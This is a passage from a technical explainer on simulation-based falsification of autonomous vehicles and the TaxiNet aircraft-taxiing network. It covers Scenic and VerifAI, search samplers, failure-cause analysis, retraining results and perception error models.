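11      with color Color(VerifaiRange(0,1), VerifaiRange(0,1), VerifaiRange(0,1))
12  van = new Car left of wreck by Range(1, 2),
13      facing roadDirection,
14      with behavior SetOff(Range(15, 30))
15  require (distance from ego to intersection) > 60
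16  require[0.5] gap < 4
```

Line 1 loads the definitions for CARLA, a driving simulator, including the road layout and the classes for cars and cones.

Lines 2 to 5 define a behaviour for a van that appears further down. The van waits until the tested car comes within the trigger distance, then drives along its lane at 5 m/s. At every time step, Scenic collects the actions of all road users, the simulator advances by one step, and Scenic reads back the new positions. A behaviour can also contain interrupts, which could, for example, make the van brake fully whenever an object came within 5 m and then carry on as before.

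Line 6 creates the tested car, which Scenic calls the ego. The line gives no position, so Scenic places the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. Line 7 places a cone 30 to 50 m ahead, with every distance in that range equally likely. Lines 8 to 11 put the disabled car 2 to 6 m beyond the cone, up to 20 degrees askew, in a colour mixed from red, green and blue. Lines 12 to 14 add the van in the lane to the left. It sets off when the tested car is 15 to 30 m away and may obstruct the lane change.

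Line 15 is a hard constraint that requires every scene to be more than 60 m from an intersection. Line 16 is a soft constraint that requires a gap below 4 m, and Scenic enforces it with a probability of 0.5. Half of the scenes therefore have such a gap because Scenic enforces the constraint, and half of the rest have one by chance, for a total of 75%.

Scenic satisfies the constraints by rejection sampling: it draws a complete scene, checks every requirement, and draws again if the scene fails one. Some requirements apply automatically, such as the rule that objects must not overlap. If the requirements contradict each other, the process never ends. For all the reasonable programs that Fremont and colleagues tried, however, it needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic also rules out some positions in advance because they can't meet the requirements. If a car has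 to reach an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 m/s, Scenic excludes starting points more than 150 m away.

Rejection changes the distribution of scenes, though. On a bend, the point 50 m straight ahead of a car may be in a field, so Scenic discards many scenes on bends, and straight roads become more common than they are on the map. A failure rate measured on scenes from a Scenic program applies to the distribution after these rejections. This matters for later tools such as ScenicProver, which attach probability bounds to simulation tests.

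"Range" samples from a fixed distribution, while "VerifaiRange" declares an external parameter, whose value VerifAI chooses and can base on earlier results. In this program, VerifAI controls the speed and the colour, and the distances stay random. A colour that leads to a crash in one run may therefore be harmless in the next because the cone is farther away. Testers have to declare the distances as external parameters if they want VerifAI to search them too.

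### A car behind a building is not a missed car

To trace a crash to a misdetection, engineers compare the network's output with the simulator's record of the scene. If the network missed an object, they also need to know whether the camera could see it, which Scenic often determined incorrectly before version 3.

The earlier versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. To decide whether an object was visible, they checked only whether the corners of its rectangle lay within the camera's range and angle of view, ignoring any building in between. The flat geometry also caused false collisions. For example, Scenic rejected any scene with a robot vacuum cleaner under a table because their rectangles overlapped.

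Version 3 of Scenic gives objects precise three-dimensional shapes and lets them pitch and roll as well as turn. It determines whether an object is visible by tracing rays from the camera to the object and checking whether anything blocks them. In one demonstration, a car crosses an intersection and stays hidden behind buildings until it is close to the automated car. Version 2 would have labelled the car as visible while still behind a building. Users of the earlier versions had to remove such images by hand.

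Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes with a crossing car, and the network reports no car in 100 of them. Suppose also that a building completely hides the car in 60 of those 100 scenes and in none of the others. The network has then missed 40 of the remaining 940 cars, or 4.3%. With the old labels, the miss rate would be 10%.

The old check could also record a phantom object when the network correctly reported a lorry. If a long lorry crosses close in front of the camera, both of its ends may lie outside the field of view, so none of its corners counts as visible.

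A wrong visibility label can lead engineers to fix the wrong problem, though it doesn't affect whether a run counts as a crash, because the specification uses distances. If a car emerges from behind a building and a collision follows, they may retrain the network when they should have made the automated car approach the intersection more slowly. Retraining with the wrong labels could even teach the network to report cars behind walls. Ray tracing checks only whether a solid object blocks the view, so an unobstructed car in thick fog still counts as visible.

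### The loop between VerifAI and the simulator

VerifAI needs a simulator, the code of the system under test, a specification, and a description of the possible scenes, either as a Scenic program or as a set of ranges. In each run, the sampler picks values for the scene parameters, and VerifAI sends them to the simulator, which runs the scene and returns the trajectories of all objects. A program called the monitor then calculates the robustness value, and VerifAI adds the run to its error table if the value is negative. An active sampler also uses the value to choose the next scene.

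The simulator runs as a separate program that exchanges only parameters and trajectories with VerifAI. This makes it fairly easy to connect a new simulator, such as the flight simulator X-Plane for tests of TaxiNet, a neural network that processes camera images for taxiing aircraft. VerifAI can also use several simulators at once.

The loop is also useful without feedback. Dreossi and colleagues recreated a collision in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal Uber crash there. A car turning left hit an automated car driving straight through an intersection, where stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. By randomly varying the starting positions, the researchers could work out how early a warning from a "smart" intersection would have to arrive to reliably prevent the collision.

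### One cross-entropy update by hand

Random sampling picks each scene independently, while Halton sampling spreads the scenes evenly, as it did in the braking study. Both are passive, meaning they pick the same scenes whether or not the car crashes. VerifAI's two main active samplers use cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation, respectively.

Cross-entropy sampling shifts probability towards values that have led to violations. A simple version divides each parameter's range into intervals and gives each interval a probability. *Falsification of Driving Systems*, a guide to the 2026 benchmark ScenicRules, which uses VerifAI, has an example configuration with five intervals, a threshold of 0 and a smoothing factor of 0.9.

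Suppose the search varies only one parameter, the hue of the disabled car, and the colour circle is divided into five equal bands. The first band runs from red through orange to yellow, and a scene violates the specification exactly when the car's hue is in this band. Each band starts with a probability of 0.2. Runs with a robustness value of 0 or more leave these probabilities unchanged.

Then the sampler picks an orange car and the run ends in a crash. The distribution that best fits this one failure puts all the probability in the first band: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The sampler moves only a tenth of the way there:

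new distribution = 0.9 × old distribution + 0.1 × (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The first band rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, and each of the others falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Further violations have the following effect:

| Violations so far | Probability of the red-to-yellow band | Probability of each other band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
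| 10 | 0.721 | 0.070 |

Random sampling would need 50 runs on average to find ten violations, while this sampler needs about 24. But it finds the first violation no faster than random sampling, because the probabilities stay equal until then. If failures are rare, most of the effort goes into finding the first one. A higher threshold, such as +5, helps because near misses then shift the probabilities too.

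The sampler can also get stuck on one group of failures. If green cars caused crashes too, the sampler would eventually pick almost entirely from one of the two bands, and chance would decide which. The guide also offers a multi-armed bandit sampler, which divides its samples between intervals that have produced failures and intervals it has rarely tried.

Bayesian optimisation estimates the robustness value of every scene, including those it hasn't simulated, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries a scene where the estimate is low or very uncertain. It learns from runs that pass, which is its main advantage over cross-entropy with a threshold of 0. In the earlier example of the one-second miss, three passing runs would steer it towards shorter distances. It has more trouble with abrupt changes, such as the one between 25 and 27 mph in the braking study.

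### Was it the colour?

VerifAI's error table has a row for each violating run and a column for each scene parameter. For numerical parameters, VerifAI can apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of parameters that vary most across the rows. For categories such as the car model, it finds the most frequent values. If nine of ten rows contain an orange car, the colour is an obvious possible cause of the violations.

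An active sampler makes this evidence harder to interpret. After ten violations in the toy example, 72% of new scenes have a car in the red-to-yellow band. If some crashes had a different cause, such as a slow reaction time, 72% of those would also involve such a car. Engineers therefore have to compare the violating runs with the ones that passed. Better still, they can keep the rest of the scene fixed and change only the car's colour.

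Fremont and colleagues ran this kind of test on a single image from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a squeezeDet network reported three cars where there was one. They wrote Scenic programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, generated 150 images from each program, and measured precision, the share of reported cars that are real. Precision on the original image was 33.3%.

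| What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% |
| Background | 50.5% |

The car's closeness to the camera and the angle of view were more likely causes than its model and colour, which had at first looked like the main cause. When further programs kept the car close, varying its model made little difference. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training images with images of close cars. On the general test set, precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall, the share of real cars that the network finds, fell from 92.7% to 91.6%.

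Dreossi and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind for the traffic cones. Rerunning the same scene with a blue car would have been a simple check.

Some violations don't involve perception. Fremont and colleagues also tested a driving agent in CARLA with a planner and a controller but no perception component. It had to turn right at an intersection while another car ran a red light, and the specification required it to stay more than 5 m from that car. VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and the agent violated the specification in about 21% on one map and 17% on the other. It failed most often at intersections with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once. If the agent had used a camera, engineers might well have blamed the perception network. They could check whether the planner fails on its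 own by simulating each counterexample again with perfect perception, as in the first step of the braking study.

### Ranking the rules

A car that swerves onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a cone breaks one rule to keep another. Joining the two rules with "and" treats them as equally important, even if they aren't. In 2021, researchers extended VerifAI to search for violations of several requirements at once and to run simulations in parallel.

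*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a benchmark with 19 driving rules, including rules on collisions, lane keeping, speed, progress and passenger comfort. A "rulebook" states which rules take priority over others. Each broken rule adds 2^m to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. For four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together.

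To check the ranking, the researchers compared it with an existing collection of human judgements about which of two drives is better. The rulebook's ranking matched the human preference in 80.9% of cases, while the typical annotator matched the majority about 84% of the time.

The benchmark has 200 common traffic situations and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, running 30 simulations per situation with a bandit sampler. Depending on the agent and the type of situation, between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule. A run can break a rule without a crash, for example by passing another vehicle too closely, so these are not crash rates.

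In one of the situations, an oncoming car turned left across the tested car's path. In one run, the tested car failed to yield and hit it. In another, it avoided the collision by swerving, but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. A search that only looked for collisions would have counted the second run as a success. Both agents get their information from the simulator rather than from camera images, so these results don't concern perception. Scenic can also supply scenes for systems with cameras.

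### Language models as authors of scenes

Language models now help write the scenario programs. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn summaries of the Californian collision reports into Scenic programs. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and usually needed only minor corrections. The remaining errors mostly concerned complicated positions and behaviours.

*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 language models on the same task, using 146 programs with plain English descriptions. Eleven researchers rated GPT-4o's programs highest. Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, an open model small enough to run locally, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. Newer models are much better at programming, so these results probably understate what is possible now.

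A program without syntax errors may still fail in the simulator, for instance because it places a car where the map has no road. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 99.9% of the programs from a specially trained model compiled, but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation. Even a valid simulation may not match the description. If the model puts the disabled car beside the cones instead of behind them, the search will run without errors but miss the failure.

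### Reusing the first eight seconds

Most falsifiers simulate every run from the beginning, even if it differs from an earlier one only near the end. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition by using the kind of planning algorithm that robots use to find a path around obstacles. The algorithm builds a tree of partial simulations, where each branch continues an earlier run under new conditions, and searches for any state that violates the specification.

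Suppose ten runs of 10 seconds each are identical for the first 8 seconds. Simulating them separately takes 100 seconds of simulated time. With a tree, the shared 8 seconds are simulated once, followed by ten endings of 2 seconds each, for a total of 28 seconds. This works only if the simulator can resume a run from the middle.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a car that uses a neural-network controller to avoid obstacles, and the method performed better than the alternatives they tried. It may be particularly useful for perception errors that depend on timing, such as the flickering detections that prevented braking in the earlier example, because the search can change the scene at one moment without changing what came before.

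### How the search tools compare in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared benchmarks. Eight tools took part in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers named no winner. The comparison isn't quite even, because some teams tuned their tools to individual benchmarks and not every tool attempted every requirement.

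The report includes random sampling as a baseline, and it is enough for some requirements. In the part of the competition with a fixed input format, it found a violation of one requirement on gear changes after 1.5 simulations on average. Another requirement was that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling found no violation of it in ten trials. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in every trial, after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, found one in its first simulation every time.

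The prompts for GPT-5 include the original signal names, so it can use names such as "throttle" and "brake" to guess that full throttle will break a speed limit. It might also guess that an orange car makes a bad background for traffic cones, but the competition doesn't test this because none of its benchmarks includes perception or takes images as input. The benchmarks cover an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a line of cars following each other, an F-16's system for avoiding the ground, a pacemaker and several other systems. Some use neural networks for control, such as holding a magnet in position or regulating a steam condenser. No tool found an input that violated the steam condenser's requirement.

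A limit of 1,500 simulations is also high for a driving simulator. Chang and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per run. At that speed, one trial of 1,500 runs would take more than eight hours, and ten trials for a single requirement would take about three and a half days.

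## Aircraft taxiing: finding, explaining and repairing a camera network's failures

The traffic-cone search produced one published scene. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) went further with the same toolkit by measuring how often a system failed, working out why, retraining its network and measuring again. The system, TaxiNet, uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

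TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, but it addresses a real problem. Ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities, according to Boeing (2025). Earlier that year, Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board.

### Thirty seconds on a runway

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (CTE), which is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The flight simulator X-Plane renders the images and calculates the aircraft's motion, so the simulation is closed-loop.

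Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, or G(CTE ≤ 1.5). To get more varied tests, the researchers let the aircraft start up to 8 m to one side, which would violate this requirement immediately. They therefore gave it ten seconds to reach the centreline:

F[0,10] G(CTE ≤ 1.5)

Within the first ten seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. F takes the most favourable starting moment, which is always the tenth second, because a later start never increases the largest distance that follows. The robustness value is therefore 1.5 minus the largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30. An aircraft that strays at most 1.2 m in that time gets +0.3, and one that reaches 31.5 m gets −30. The first ten seconds don't affect the value, so an aircraft could leave the runway, return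 in time and still pass. The researchers counted departures from the runway separately.

The search covered six scene parameters, which a Scenic program described:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Position along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
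| Rain | none in two-thirds of scenes, otherwise 25% to 100% |

The program allowed rain only with suitable clouds. The researchers also chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds, which ruled out failures caused by an impossible start.

Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim the search at known gaps. After drawing its first conclusions, the team learned the training details, trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

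### Reading the causes off the plots

The team simulated more than 4,000 randomly chosen scenes. TaxiNet satisfied the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, and explaining them was harder.

VerifAI's table contained the scene parameters and robustness value of every run, including those that passed, so the team could compare good and bad conditions. They plotted the robustness value against each parameter and drew a line through the medians. Six parameters were few enough to inspect by eye, and the team did not use VerifAI's automatic analysis.

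The plot for time of day showed that nearly all late-morning runs passed, while TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning. In the plot for distance, the robustness value was fairly even along the runway except for starts between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered off and the value fell to about −30. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m. In the simulated images, the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings.

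The effect of clouds was more puzzling because it depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under them. A plot against cloud type alone would have averaged the two effects and could have hidden both. The team found the reversal by drawing a separate time-of-day curve for each cloud type.

### Switching off the shadow

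The failures on clear afternoons were surprising because the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness could not be the problem, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton points. They ran the test once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared without them.

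The evidence is weaker for the other two causes, dim light and obscured markings. The team inferred both effects from the plots, the images and the map, but they don't report rerunning those scenes with brighter light or repainted lines.

Researchers from NASA and Boeing found a similar pattern in a centreline-tracking network, also tested in X-Plane. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports a high success rate from about 9 am to 1 pm and a sharp drop afterwards, when the wing casts a shadow on the runway. They allowed deviations of up to 40 feet (12 m), so these afternoon failures were far larger than a slight drift past 1.5 m. Another of their runs failed because the aircraft had run out of fuel and didn't move, which had nothing to do with perception.

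The shadow doesn't affect every network trained for this task. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested a publicly available version of TaxiNet and found that the evening shadow made no significant difference. The weakness therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a list of causes for one version may not apply to the next.

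### Side strips and skid marks

The public version has a different weakness. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a starting point from which the aircraft followed a marking at the side of the runway instead of the centreline and drove off the edge. When they covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft completed the run. It also completed the run at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network.

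A random search needed 145 simulations on average to hit this failure once. Chakraborty and Bansal found it with a grid instead. They divided the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway and its heading into 101 steps each, or about a million combinations. For each combination, they rendered one image and recorded the steering command. An algorithm then worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every start from which these commands lead off the runway. The calculation took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every start would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The calculation was faster because runs that pass through the same point can share its image.

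The shortcut depends on having few parameters. With 101 steps for each of six parameters, the grid would have about a trillion points. In their 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the set of unsafe starts, which let them include three times of day and two cloud conditions. Their results are somewhat less certain, because the approximation can be wrong in places.

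Proving that a taxiing system is safe is difficult because the images must be described mathematically. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses taxiing as a benchmark and describes an earlier approach that replaced the camera with a network that generates runway images. Verification tools then checked the starting conditions, divided into 128 × 128 cells. Such a proof covers the generated images, which may differ from those of X-Plane or a real camera.

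Skid marks show how much depends on the choice of scene parameters. Fremont and colleagues included a tyre mark on the runway but removed it because its effect was negligible. A year later, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) used 500 simulations to train a decision tree that predicts when a TaxiNet network will fail, so that another controller can take over. A tree based on time, weather and starting position mostly gave alerts on clear afternoons, which is consistent with the shadow causing failures. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (305 m) along it.

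At that point, a long stretch of black skid marks covers the white centreline. Torfah and colleagues added information about skid marks over the last ten time steps to the tree's inputs. The tree then raised an alert after the aircraft had driven over the marks for ten time steps, and a simple controller imitating a human pilot brought the aircraft back to the centre. The aircraft can recover from a small patch but not from a long one, so testing with a single tyre mark would not reveal the danger.

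### True positions in place of estimates

A plot can link failures to shadows without showing whether the network or the controller is at fault. To find out, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples, giving the controller the aircraft's exact position and heading from X-Plane instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the requirement every time, so all the failures they had found were due to the network's errors, in the sense that none would have happened with correct estimates.

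Chakraborty and Bansal applied the same idea to all starting conditions at once. They calculated the set of unsafe starts for the real network and for a perfect one, and attributed the difference to vision. Most of the extra unsafe starts were near the edges of the runway, particularly when the aircraft pointed away from the centreline and the camera captured little of the runway.

The substitution test has a blind spot. It shows how the controller behaves with perfect estimates, but a fragile controller may work well with those and fail after an error that a better one would tolerate. The controller in the public version of TaxiNet makes this easy to calculate. With the offset in metres and the heading error in degrees, it uses the formula

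turn rate = tan(−0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error)

Suppose the network overestimates the heading error by 2° in every image and gets everything else right. The aircraft starts on the centreline, drifts to one side and settles on a path parallel to it, where the turn rate is zero. There, the true heading error is 0° but the estimate is 2°. For the two terms to cancel, the offset must be −0.44 × 2 / 0.74 = −1.2 m, so the aircraft still meets the 1.5 m requirement.

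Suppose an engineer had chosen 0.30 instead of 0.74. The same error would lead to an offset of −0.44 × 2 / 0.30 = −2.9 m, which violates the requirement. With the true heading, the aircraft stays on the centreline under both controllers. The test would therefore attribute the violation to the network, even though changing one number in the controller would also remove it. Engineers who relied on the test alone would retrain the network and keep a controller that lets small network errors cause failures.

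Engineers have to test such a controller with errors as well as without them to expose it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this for a taxiing controller in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They set limits on the perception error, assume that it takes the worst possible value within those limits at every moment, and calculate from which starting states the aircraft remains safe. They can then repeat the calculation for different controller settings and choose the settings with the largest safety margin. If the error limits are too wide, the analysis may reject a controller that would cope with any error the network really makes.

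Substitution becomes harder when the system has more components. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators knew that the car had predicted the pedestrian's path wrongly. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) point out that this error could have come from a faulty prediction component or from a wrong label supplied by perception, and that the planner might also have been unable to handle a pedestrian crossing there. Their tool uses the simulator to build an idealised substitute for each component and reruns the scene with each one. On a benchmark of real bugs, it identified the responsible component every time.

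The choice of substitute affects what such a result means. In *MoDitector* (2025), a study of driving software in the CARLA simulator, replacing perception's output with true object positions prevented 89.2% of the failures the tool had attributed to perception. In the remaining cases, correct perception didn't guarantee safe decisions by the later components. For planning and control, the substitute was immediate braking, which prevented 100% of the failures attributed to them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because braking to a stop can also prevent many crashes that the planner did not cause. TaxiNet avoids this difficulty because an aircraft has only one true position and heading.

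Better estimates can make a system perform worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) gives this as one reason it is hard to blame a single component of a machine learning system. If engineers had tuned a controller to compensate for a network's constant bias, the controller would steer wrongly when given the true position, and the substitution test would point to the controller as the cause.

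### Retraining with images from the simulator

After identifying the network as the source of the failures, Fremont and colleagues retrained it. They generated entirely new training sets of the same size as the original and kept the training settings unchanged. X-Plane supplies the true position for every image, so they didn't have to label the data by hand.

| Network | Where the training images came from | Runs that satisfied the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
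|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the original training set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | random scenes from the search's Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | the same ranges, evenly covered | 83% | 0.6% |
| Targeted | extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the generic images. They included every time of day and type of cloud, and the failures linked to shadows and dim light disappeared. The difference between 82% and 83% could be sampling error, which is about plus or minus one percentage point for 4,000 runs. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in departures from the runway is much too large to be sampling error. The researchers don't explain this drop, but the more even coverage may have left fewer situations for which the network had no similar training image.

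Neither generic nor Halton images solved the problem at the intersection. For the targeted set, the team therefore raised the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. The total number of images stayed the same, and the share from the other 1,200 m of runway fell from 60% to 15%. The team could have found the two weak stretches without the plots, because VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler converged on almost the same ones.

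The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, the targeted network did worse than the generic and Halton ones. The overall success rate rose to 86% only because the gains on the weak stretches outweighed these losses. As the researchers say, a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

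The figures also come from the same runway and simulator as the training images. They measure how well retraining repaired failures within this range of scenes, and a runway with different markings could produce other failures.

### Why more intersection images lowered the success rate

The team also tried adding images to the generic set instead of replacing it. They continued training the generic network, which had a success rate of 82%, with 20% more images. Success rose to 85% when the added images came from the generic program, stayed at 82% when they came from the failures that the cross-entropy sampler had found, and fell to 73% when they showed only the stretch around the intersection.

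Further training helped when the images were generic, so it was not the cause by itself. The network kept all its old images, but they made up a smaller share of the total. The additional images came from between 1,350 and 1,550 m, a tenth of the runway. About 10 of every 100 generic images already showed this stretch, and adding 20 more raised its share to 30 out of 120, or a quarter.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the images, and the same internal parameters process every image. A very simple model illustrates the conflict. Suppose training can adjust only one number, a correction in metres that the network adds to every estimate of the offset. Ordinary images need a correction of 0 m and intersection images need 4 m. The value that minimises the average squared error is the weighted mean of the two:

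| Share of intersection images | Correction after training | Error on ordinary images | Error at the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 3.6 m |
| 25% | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |

A constant error in the estimated offset makes the aircraft settle that far from the centreline. The additional images therefore reduce the margin on ordinary stretches from 1.1 m to 0.5 m, so a small further error is enough to cause a violation. The aircraft still violates the requirement at the intersection.

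A real network has many parameters and can learn to treat the intersection differently, so the conflict is usually less severe. The conflict is still a likely explanation for the fall to 73%, though Fremont and colleagues don't establish the cause. They had also added intersection images to the validation set, the separate images used to check progress during training, which made the check less sensitive to drops in performance on the rest of the runway.

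Chakraborty and colleagues encountered catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, when they retrained the public version of TaxiNet on failures from one runway. They kept the original training images and adjusted the number of failure images so that there were enough to influence the network without making it lose its earlier abilities. The set of unsafe starts shrank by 20%. On a runway not used for the additional images, some starts became safe and others became unsafe. The aircraft also failed where another runway merged from the right, a layout missing from the additional images.

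They selected these images by whether the aircraft would leave the runway rather than by the size of the network's error. The aircraft completed the run from some starts despite large errors, but a small error was enough to take it off the runway from others. Retraining on the images with the largest errors would therefore have included harmless images and missed some dangerous ones.

Retraining can create new failures, so engineers have to search the whole scene space again afterwards. Rerunning only the old counterexamples would not have shown that a network had become worse on another part of the runway.

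Chakraborty and colleagues also left TaxiNet unchanged and trained a second network to recognise images that lead to failure. Each time it flags one, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s. This reduced the unsafe share of starting conditions from 25.75% to 14.83%. However, at 25 images a second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds to stop from its normal speed of 5 m/s, and the researchers calculated the unsafe starts over only ten seconds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from slowed aircraft that would still leave the runway after those ten seconds.

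## Injecting perception errors without rendering images

The Berkeley team tested whether TaxiNet's failures came from its network by replacing the network's estimates with true positions. In error injection, the tester instead deliberately corrupts the true state of the scene and passes the corrupted version to the vehicle's planner and controller. The simulator therefore doesn't have to render images for a network to process.

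Testers usually corrupt the object list, which is the perception component's summary of the scene and has entries such as "car, 40 m ahead, moving at 12 m/s". They can delete an entry, add a nonexistent object, shift a position or deliver the whole list late. The always-wrong classifier used to find the region of uncertainty was a crude version of this, with one error that lasted for the whole run. Later methods inject intermittent errors, and some copy the error statistics of a real detector.

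### Short gaps and long gaps

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Andrea Piazzoni and three co-authors proposed the perception error model, a statistical stand-in for the sensors and the perception component together. They wrote it as

PEM(W) = W + E

where W is the list of real objects and E is the error. With perfect perception, E is zero. The researchers connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to a driving simulator, bypassed Apollo's own perception and gave it the corrupted list instead.

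They designed the errors by hand. They modeled missed objects with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain had two states, "detected" and "missed". One parameter fixed the share of time spent in each state, and another fixed how long a state lasted on average.

An accuracy score doesn't separate these two settings. If a system detects the car ahead 90% of the time, it may miss the car for 0.1 s in every second or for 2 s in every 20. At 15 m/s, the following vehicle travels 1.5 m during the short gap and 30 m during the long one. That is probably why the length of the gaps mattered so much when Apollo followed another vehicle. A higher detection rate also reduced collisions, but only up to a rate of about 75%.

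Position errors did little harm. In two tests, the researchers added random noise to a pedestrian's perceived position, up to 12% of the distance and 1.5° in direction. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even without noise, so the fault lay in its decision-making. When the pedestrian walked across the road, Apollo kept about the same clearance at every noise level.

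A further test with the walking pedestrian did reveal another weakness. It recreated the tracking fault from the fatal Uber crash in Tempe: Apollo detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes lost the history of their movement. As the probability of losing it approached 50%, Apollo stopped predicting that the pedestrian would cross its path, and it didn't brake. Frequent short interruptions had been fairly harmless when Apollo was behind another vehicle, because that vehicle was already in its path, whereas a pedestrian still at the roadside is a hazard only because of where they are heading.

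### A perception error model in two formulas

A more realistic model lets the miss probability depend on the scene. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports simulations and real drives in which detection depended strongly on distance. In a 10 mph drive where a person partly blocked the view, the system's confidence started high and then collapsed, and its detections became inconsistent over time.

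In the following model, d is the distance to an object in metres, h is the fraction of it that is occluded, and m is 1 if the system missed the object in the previous image and 0 if it didn't. The coefficients are invented for illustration.

miss probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −6 + 0.05d + 3h + 4m

reported distance = d + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 + 0.01d

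| Object | Miss probability after a detection | Miss probability after a miss | Average gap at 20 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m away, fully visible | 0.7% | 27% | 0.07 s |
| 60 m away, half hidden | 18% | 92% | 0.66 s |

At every time step, the simulator calculates the miss probability for each object and draws a random number to decide whether the object stays on the list. If it stays, the second formula adds noise to its distance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m at 60 m.

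*CoPEM* (2022) uses a separate pair of error models for each condition, one for whether the vehicle detects an object and one for errors in the object's position and other parameters, so the detection rate can be higher directly ahead than at the sides. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses error models to analyze controllers mathematically. Its models include random jumps, measurement noise and a bias within fixed limits.

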